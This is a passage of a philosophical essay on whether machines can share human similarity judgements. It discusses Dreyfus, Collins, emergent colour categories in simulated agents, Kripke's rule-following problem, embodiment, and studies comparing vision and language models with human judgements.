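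Collins would expect this to cause trouble, since a nod and a handshake are different movements but both are greetings. Dreyfus might add that a robot's body could lead it to group things in its own way. A robot with a two-fingered gripper, for example, might judge objects similar mainly by whether they fit between its fingers.

Robotics researchers have little reason to correct such differences if the robot does its job. *Sensorimotor Alignment* (2026) examines whether how closely a model's representations match the structure of robot movements can predict a robot's success. In one set of tests, a robot succeeds if it puts a named object stably in or on the right container within 900 steps. It can do this without knowing that the object is more like a bowl than a ball.

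### Agents that make up their own words

Collins's argument suggests a different experiment, in which machines correct each other. Steels and Belpaeme (2005), in *Coordinating perceptually grounded categories through language*, created small populations of simulated agents, typically ten, and gave them 1,269 colour samples. The agents began with no colour categories and no words. They learned both by playing a guessing game:

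1. Two agents see the same few colours, and one of them, the speaker, knows which colour is the target.
2. The speaker looks for one of its categories that fits the target better than any of its other categories do, and that doesn't apply to the other colours. If it has none, the game fails.
3. The speaker gives its strongest word for that category, or makes up a new one from random syllables.
4. The hearer points to the colour that best fits the word. If it doesn't know the word, the speaker points to the target, and the hearer links the word to a category that picks it out, creating one if necessary.
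5. If the hearer points to the wrong colour, the speaker shows it the right one, and the hearer adjusts its words and categories.

A successful game strengthens the link between a word and a category. Suppose the hearer has two words for a category, each with a strength of 0.5. If a game with the first word succeeds, that word's strength rises to 0.6 and the second word's falls to 0.4. The hearer is then more likely to use the first word when it speaks, so the population gradually settles on one word. The categories change too, because an agent that keeps misunderstanding a word has to change which colours the word applies to.

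To find out whether the agents needed to talk at all, Steels and Belpaeme ran other simulations in which each agent only had to tell one colour from three others. In some populations, each agent learned this on its own. In others, the most successful agents passed on their categories to slightly altered copies of themselves, as in natural selection. Both methods produced agents that were good at telling colours apart. The table shows how much their categories differed on the researchers' measure, where zero means identical.

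| How agents acquired categories | Difference within a population | Difference between populations |
|---|---|---|
| Individual learning | 9.2 to 9.8 | 10.1 to 11.3 |
| Simulated evolution | 0.05 to 0.40 | 3.7 to 6.3 |

The individual learners developed different categories, even though they had identical colour vision and the same task. Evolution made the agents within each population almost identical, but the categories differed between populations. Agents that played the guessing game could also develop shared categories without evolution, even though the colours appeared at random, with no natural pattern to discover.

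This supports Collins's view that a community can create agreement that its members' bodies and surroundings don't produce by themselves. But agreement among agents doesn't imply agreement with people. Steels and Belpaeme measured whether agents understood one another and how similar the agents' categories were to each other, and accepted that these might be quite different from human categories. The evolved populations show that a group can agree almost perfectly on categories that another group doesn't share.

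The researchers gave the agents a standard model of human colour vision, which was some help towards human-like categories. An agent with this model can find red and violet alike for much the same reason people do, so the simulations still include part of the body's influence on colour. They also give every agent the same colour vision. Jameson, in *Sharing perceptually grounded categories in uniform and nonuniform populations*, objects that human colour vision varies in important ways that the model leaves out.

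Two other replies concern how far the game resembles human language. Vogt and Smith (2005), in *Learning colour words is slow*, point out that children take much longer than the agents to learn what colour words refer to. Harnad (2005), in *Language and the game of life*, argues that colours are unlike most other categories, and that language is useful mainly because people can teach each other new categories by describing them. The agents in the guessing game can't do this because they can only name colours that are in front of them both.

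### Could a machine be given needs?

Steels and Belpaeme illustrate their game with mushrooms that are edible or inedible depending on their shade of orange. Their agents don't eat, however, so an agent that confuses the two kinds only loses the game. Designers could try to add the missing consequences by giving machines simulated drives.

Suppose an agent had a store of water that ran down over time, and the agent stopped working if the store was empty. Like a thirsty person, it would have a reason to treat water and juice as alike when it was running low. Researchers could compare its groupings with those of an identical agent without this need, and then with those of thirsty people. If the need changed the agent's judgements in the same way that thirst changes people's, this would directly support the third of Dreyfus's constraints, what counts as satisfaction.

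Dreyfus would probably object that the store of water is just another objective chosen by a programmer. But people didn't choose to need water either. A more practical difficulty is that people also need company, comfort and respect, and it is much less clear how to simulate those needs than the need for food and drink.

Another proposal is to let bodies and needs evolve together in a simulated world, instead of designing them. This might not lead to human-like similarity judgements, because populations in the colour simulations settled on different categories even when they evolved under the same conditions. A creature with a different body in a different world would be even less likely to share our categories. The designers could favour creatures that agreed with people, but human judgements would then guide the process, as they do in AligNet.

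### Copying the brain

Dreyfus's remaining constraint was the structure of the brain. One way to bring a machine closer to it is to train the machine on brain activity. *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025) does this and, unlike most of the work on toddlers and robots, tests its models on people's odd-one-out choices from THINGS. But recordings of brain activity are more like another set of human answers than a copy of the brain's structure. They come from someone who already has a body, a language and years of experience.

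A more ambitious proposal is brain emulation, which would copy a brain's structure in enough detail for a computer to reproduce how it works. An emulation of an adult's brain might well group a tree stump with a chair, because the original person had sat on both. That would suggest that a machine can keep a human sense of similarity without a body, but not that it could acquire that sense without one.

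An emulation of a newborn's brain would be a better test, because it would start with the inborn structure that Quine and Dreyfus thought important but still have almost everything to learn. In principle, researchers could give one copy a simulated human body, another a very different body, and a third only conversation, and see which came to group things as people do. They would also have to consider whether it was right to bring up a copy of a human baby this way.

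## Is giving the same answers the same as sharing the judgement?

Suppose the emulated baby brought up on conversation alone gave the same answers as people on every similarity test anyone could devise. Some philosophers would still deny that it shared people's judgements. Whether they are right depends on what sharing a judgement requires.

A machine could learn to sort donations in a charity shop by studying where volunteers shelved things last year. The easiest standard it could meet is agreement with the volunteers on tested cases, choosing the same shelves for last year's donations. A long list of what went where would be enough for that, without any sense of similarity. A harder standard is agreement on cases that neither the volunteers nor the machine's designers foresaw. For example, if someone donates a beanbag that looks like a tree stump, the machine has to put it where the volunteers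 would.

The hardest standard to meet is answerability, which means taking part in the practice and being open to correction within it. If a volunteer puts the beanbag with the garden ornaments, the others may tell her that this is a mistake, and she may see why and shelve the next one differently. She can also object when they get something wrong, and they have reason to listen.

Nearly all the evidence about machines comes from tested cases. AligNet improved models' agreement with people even on pictures and tasks outside its training data, but researchers had chosen those pictures in advance.

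### Plus and quus

The best-known argument that past agreement can't settle which rule someone is following comes from Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose a woman has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have said 5, because by "plus" she has always meant a function that Kripke calls quus:

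x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise.

Every sum she has ever done fits quus as well as it fits plus.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* explains that the sceptic grants that her arithmetic and memory are perfect, and asks what fact about her makes it true that she meant plus. She might say that she learned to add x and y by putting x marbles in one heap and y in another, pushing the heaps together and counting them all. But the sceptic can reply that by "count" she meant "quount", which matches counting only for small heaps. He can reinterpret any further rule she offers, just as Wittgenstein's pupil could reinterpret his teacher's explanations.

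She might say instead that she would have answered 125 if anyone had asked her earlier. This rules out the original version of quus. But some numbers are so long that she would die before she could grasp them, so another function could match addition for all the numbers she can grasp and give 5 for the rest.

People can also be disposed to make mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) gives the example of Smith, who always forgets to carry and so answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19. If Smith means whatever function fits her answers, then 28 is correct. We want to say that she means addition and gets it wrong, but we can't infer the right answer from a description of how she would answer.

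Some early critics argued that Kripke had misread Wittgenstein, who meant to show that the paradox rested on a mistaken assumption. Verheggen writes in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40* that later philosophers mostly focused on the problem itself, whether or not it was Wittgenstein's.

A record of odd-one-out choices also rarely covers every possible triplet, so many such alternatives can fit it. Random sampling solves part of this problem. Suppose a model matches people on all of 300 triplets drawn at random from those with a clear human answer. It probably disagrees with them on fewer than one in a hundred of the others, because a model that disagreed more often would have at most a 5 per cent chance of matching all 300. This reasoning does not extend to cases that nobody has foreseen, because they cannot be randomly sampled.

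### Was the network using another definition all along?

Dreyfus suggested that when a network gives an unexpected answer, such as calling a wooden lamp a seat, it may have been using a different definition all along. This could easily be true in the sense that the designers would have got the same answer if they had shown the network the lamp a day earlier. But we can't tell from that disposition whether the network correctly applied the definition "wooden thing" or wrongly applied the definition "seat", just as we can't tell from Smith's answers alone that she has made a mistake.

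The designers call the answer a mistake because they wanted the network to find seats. Kripke similarly argued that whether an adding machine has broken down or is correctly calculating some other function depends on what its designer intended.

The same problem arises between people, and Kripke's example was about a person. Suppose two friends have agreed for years about which things are chairs, then disagree about a beanbag. Their past agreement doesn't show whether they shared one concept that one of them has now misapplied, or had two concepts that happened to match until then. One surprising answer from a network is no better proof that it never shared our concept than a surprising answer from a friend would be.

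Under Kripke's solution, which he attributes to Wittgenstein, people are entitled to say that someone means plus if the person's answers agree with theirs in enough cases, especially simple ones, and any mistakes are not too bizarre. This does not require a fact about the speaker that settles what he means. Forgetting to carry is a mistake that others can follow, while answering 5 to 68 + 57 is bizarre. A person who had been alone on an island since birth would have nobody to compare answers with, so whatever seemed right to him would be right.

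The philosopher Simon Blackburn objected that a community has the same problem as an individual. Its members have also done only finitely many sums, and whatever seems right to all of them would count as right. He added that the person on the island could compare his answers with his own past ones. If Blackburn is right, a community can't supply the fact the sceptic asked for, though it gives its members more chances to notice and settle disagreements.

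Kripke's test does not require a particular kind of body or brain. A machine would pass it if it agreed with people in enough cases and made only mistakes that people could understand. A network therefore differs less from a friend than Dreyfus's remark suggests, but there is still a difference.

We have better evidence about how a friend will apply a word to new cases than about how a new type of network will. Billions of people with similar bodies and upbringings have extended words in roughly similar ways, which is a good reason to expect a friend to do the same when deciding what to call a beanbag. A new type of network has no such track record, and some vision models have made bizarre mistakes, such as treating lizards as similar to fruit.

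Friends can also ask each other for reasons and change their minds. A network that no longer learns will label the next wooden lamp the same way, whatever anyone says about the first. But engineers can build systems that learn from objections, and people can gain more experience of how those systems behave, so neither difference has to be permanent.

### The same choice for different reasons

Two judges can also agree on one case for different reasons and therefore disagree on another. Suppose a person and a network are asked to pick the odd one out of a wooden chair, a wooden stool and a metal lamp, and both pick the lamp. The person chooses by what the objects are for, and the network by what they are made of. If a metal stool replaces the wooden one, the person still picks the lamp, but the network picks the chair.

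Mahner and colleagues looked for such differences in VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014. They used 24,102 photographs of the objects in THINGS and computed the network's odd one out in each of 20 million triplets. They then fitted one embedding to these choices and another to people's choices. The network's embedding had 70 dimensions and the human one had 68.

Under RSA, the two embeddings correlated at 0.55. The best-matched pairs of dimensions correlated at up to 0.80, but even closely matched dimensions covered slightly different things. For example, both embeddings had a dimension for animals, but the network's gave low scores to some animals and high scores to cages and mesh, perhaps because these often appear in photographs of animals.

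Mahner and colleagues tested which dimensions mattered for a choice by removing them one at a time and measuring how much the predicted probability changed. Suppose the human embedding gives a 90 per cent chance of leaving out the lamp. If this falls to 40 per cent without the dimension for sitting, but only to 85 per cent without the one for wood, the choice depends mainly on sitting.

Applying this method to 10 million triplets showed that dimensions to do with meaning mattered most in the human choices, while visual or mixed ones mattered more in the network's. In a sizeable share of triplets, people and the network made the same choice for different reasons.

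The raters who labelled the dimensions did not know whether each one came from people or a network. Four other networks also relied more on visual properties than people did, though the difference was smaller for CLIP, which was trained on captioned pictures.

However, the human embedding combines the choices of thousands of people, whose reasons may have differed. A landscaper and a botanist might both put two maples together, the landscaper because both trees survive beside roads and the botanist because they are related. A fair comparison would need a separate embedding for each person, to show how often two people make the same choice for different reasons. Without this, we know the network's reasons differ from the typical human ones, but not whether they differ more than one person's reasons differ from another's.

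### Sarcasm and slang

Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models*, looked for a similar gap between answers and what underlies them. They wrote or collected 240 sentences in six categories: conventional, idiomatic, emotional, funny, sarcastic and Gen Z slang. Half the sentences in each category were altered versions that lacked the category's main characteristic, such as "eat the bullet" in place of "bite the bullet".

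Students and four language models rated the sentences from 1 to 10 on 40 questions, such as whether a sentence was sarcastic or positive. The models rated every sentence on every question, while each student rated about 32 sentences. The researchers used 211 students' answers, so each sentence had about 28 human raters.

The researchers compared the ratings in two ways. For surface similarity, they averaged the ratings for each category of sentence on each question, then correlated the models' averages with the students'. For RSA, they used each sentence's 40 ratings to calculate the distances between individual sentences. They also tried two prompts. The second prompt included instructions to stay within the scale and justify each rating in one sentence.

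| Model | Surface, first prompt | Surface, second prompt | RSA, first prompt | RSA, second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Mistral | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.19 |

Except for Llama with the first prompt, the models matched people better on the surface than under RSA. Larger models did not do consistently better. Among three Gemma models, RSA agreement about sarcasm reached 0.71 in the largest, but agreement about emotional sentences fell from 0.70 to 0.31 from the smallest model to the largest.

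Bollepally and colleagues conclude that similar answers may come from different underlying representations of language. This may be true, but their results can't show it, because they calculated both measures from the same ratings and did not examine the models' internal numbers. The gap between the two measures could arise simply because averages hide differences between sentences. Suppose people rate one sarcastic sentence 9 for funniness and another 1, while a model rates both 5. Both averages are 5, even though only the people rated one sentence as funnier than the other.

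So the study suggests that the models knew roughly what sarcastic sentences are like in general, but were worse at telling which ones are most alike. It is hard to say how much worse than people they were, because Bollepally and colleagues report RSA correlations between groups of students of 0.95 to 1.00 in one passage and 0.75 to 0.85 in another.

### Does a judge need something at stake?

Better tests could show whether a machine has the same reasons as people and agrees with them in new cases. Philosophers would still disagree about whether that was enough for the machine to share the judgement.

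Functionalists think a state is a judgement because of what causes it, what it leads to and how it interacts with other states, whatever it is made of. For them, a machine would share our judgements if it agreed with us robustly, had similar reasons and responded to objections as we do. They can explain Smith's mistake by pointing out that she would withdraw her answer of 28 if someone showed her how to carry.

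A functionalist also has an answer about unforeseen cases. Blackburn compared a person's disposition to add with a glass's disposition to break. A glass would break if someone dropped it near Alpha Centauri, even though it would decay long before it got there. The philosopher Paul Boghossian replied that the glass would be the same kind of object there, whereas a person would need an impossibly large brain to add the largest numbers. But the case of the stump-shaped beanbag is like that of the glass, because the volunteers would not need larger brains to shelve it. So there can be a fact about where they would put the beanbag before anyone has made it.

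The philosopher John Searle thought that performing the right computations could never be enough for understanding. He held that he could understand English because he was an organism with a certain biological structure, and that whether a different chemistry could also produce understanding was an empirical question.

Thomas Fuchs, a philosopher and psychiatrist, goes further and claims that "only living beings are conscious, sensing, feeling, or thinking" (quoted in Sunday Grève 2023, *Artificial Forms of Life*). As an enactivist, he sees the mind as part of a living creature's activity in its surroundings. He argues that consciousness exists mainly to keep an organism alive, through feelings such as hunger, thirst and pain, and that all higher thought depends on these feelings. In his view, a robot can't share our form of life because it does not produce and maintain itself as an organism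 does.

In the charity shop, a volunteer might keep loose beads and button batteries away from the toys. They look different, but a small child could swallow either. A machine could learn to group them, but it would be no worse off if a child choked. Fuchs could say that it had learned where to put dangerous things without grasping what made them alike.

But the volunteer isn't in danger from the beads either. She may also know which human foods are poisonous to dogs, although she can eat them safely. So she doesn't need a personal stake in each judgement. Fuchs could answer that she can care about the child or the dog because she knows what it is to be hurt. The disagreement is then about whether something with no stake in anything can judge at all.

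Dreyfus expected that having no needs would make a machine group things differently from humans. If it does, researchers can detect the difference. If a machine without needs gives all the same answers as humans for all the same reasons, functionalists will say that it shares our judgements and Fuchs will say that it doesn't, and no similarity test could settle that disagreement.

### Could a machine share the human form of life?

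Sunday Grève accepts that having a mind like ours requires sharing the human form of life, but argues that a machine could share it. He interprets Wittgenstein's "form of life" as a pattern of activity that includes what happens before and after any single act. In one of Wittgenstein's examples, someone teaches a dog to howl as if in pain when nothing hurts. The dog isn't pretending, because its life doesn't contain the other activities that make up pretending. By the same reasoning, leaving the starfish out of a triplet would count as a human judgement only if it belonged to something like a human life.

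The main argument is a thought experiment. Suppose that humans and humanoid robots had always lived together in roughly equal numbers, and that for thousands of years nobody could tell them apart, until someone looked inside a robot's head. The robots ate, slept, grew up and had children, and perhaps differed from humans only in their brains and nerves.

Sunday Grève argues that this discovery would give neither group a good reason to deny that the other could think or feel, because their words for thinking and feeling had always covered both. He adds that our own words developed in the same way, when people knew almost nothing about brains, so those words should apply to such robots too, even though we have never met one.

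Searle would reply that these people had been mistaken about the robots, and that anyone who found no brain inside one should conclude that it had no mind. Sunday Grève asks us to imagine a close friend's head popping open over dinner to reveal wires, while the friend stays calm and starts to explain. He doubts we would conclude that our friend had never been conscious.

This is a good reason not to dismiss a machine only because of what it is made of. It is weaker as proof that a machine could really have a mind like ours, because our ordinary concepts might be wrong about what minds require. Sunday Grève recognises this problem, and sometimes says only that machines can "probably" meet the requirements. The thought experiment also assumes that robots could live exactly as humans do, so it can't show whether anyone could build them.

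His argument barely applies to existing machines. The robots in his example have nearly perfect copies of human bodies and have always belonged to human society, so they have everything Dreyfus and Collins thought important. Language models and vision models have no such bodies and have not belonged to human society in this way.

He also argues that other animals don't share any part of the human form of life, because each part depends on the whole. For him, a dog's fear resembles human fear but isn't an incomplete version of it. This seems too strict for similarity judgements. Chimpanzees, gorillas and humans are all sensitive to how an object's features fit together, and it is natural to say they share this sensitivity.

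His account makes an exception for children and for people with certain disabilities, whose abilities can be incomplete versions of the usual human ones. Madeleine would therefore share our form of life, even though she had never used her hands. A machine that a family brought up from the beginning, as Collins has suggested, would be a harder case. It might count as a family member with an unusual body, or as something that only behaved like them.

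### Bodies unlike ours

Dreyfus was interested in whether machines could have human intelligence, so he said little about what a very different body would make possible. If bodies guide generalisation, a machine with wheels and a battery might generalise well, but differently from us.

The philosopher Mark Bickhard offers a way to think about such bodies without starting from human ones. He considers systems that must act to keep themselves going. A bacterium keeps swimming while the sugar around it increases, and tumbles in a new direction when the sugar decreases. It may starve if it keeps swimming the wrong way, so its actions can succeed or fail for the bacterium itself, without a designer or a community to judge them. Combined with Dreyfus's account of skill, this suggests that two situations are alike for a system when the same action would help it in both.

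A delivery robot that couldn't climb kerbs or stairs would group them together. A person who uses a wheelchair might often do the same, so a very different body could still produce some familiar judgements. If the robot had to keep its own battery charged and had a solar panel, it might also group a wall socket with a sunny patch of pavement, which few people would do.

Several such robots could correct one another, for example by warning that a ramp was too steep to count as a way in. They might then be answerable to each other while doing badly on tests of whether they judge similarity as humans do. Their low scores would show that they did not share our judgements, but they might still have judgements of their own.

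A robot like this could also learn from conversation how people group things, as a landscaper can learn how a botanist would sort trees. If a tired person asked it for somewhere to sit, it might correctly suggest a tree stump. It would know that people group the stump with chairs, but for its own purposes it would still group the stump with kerbs and stairs, as something to drive around.
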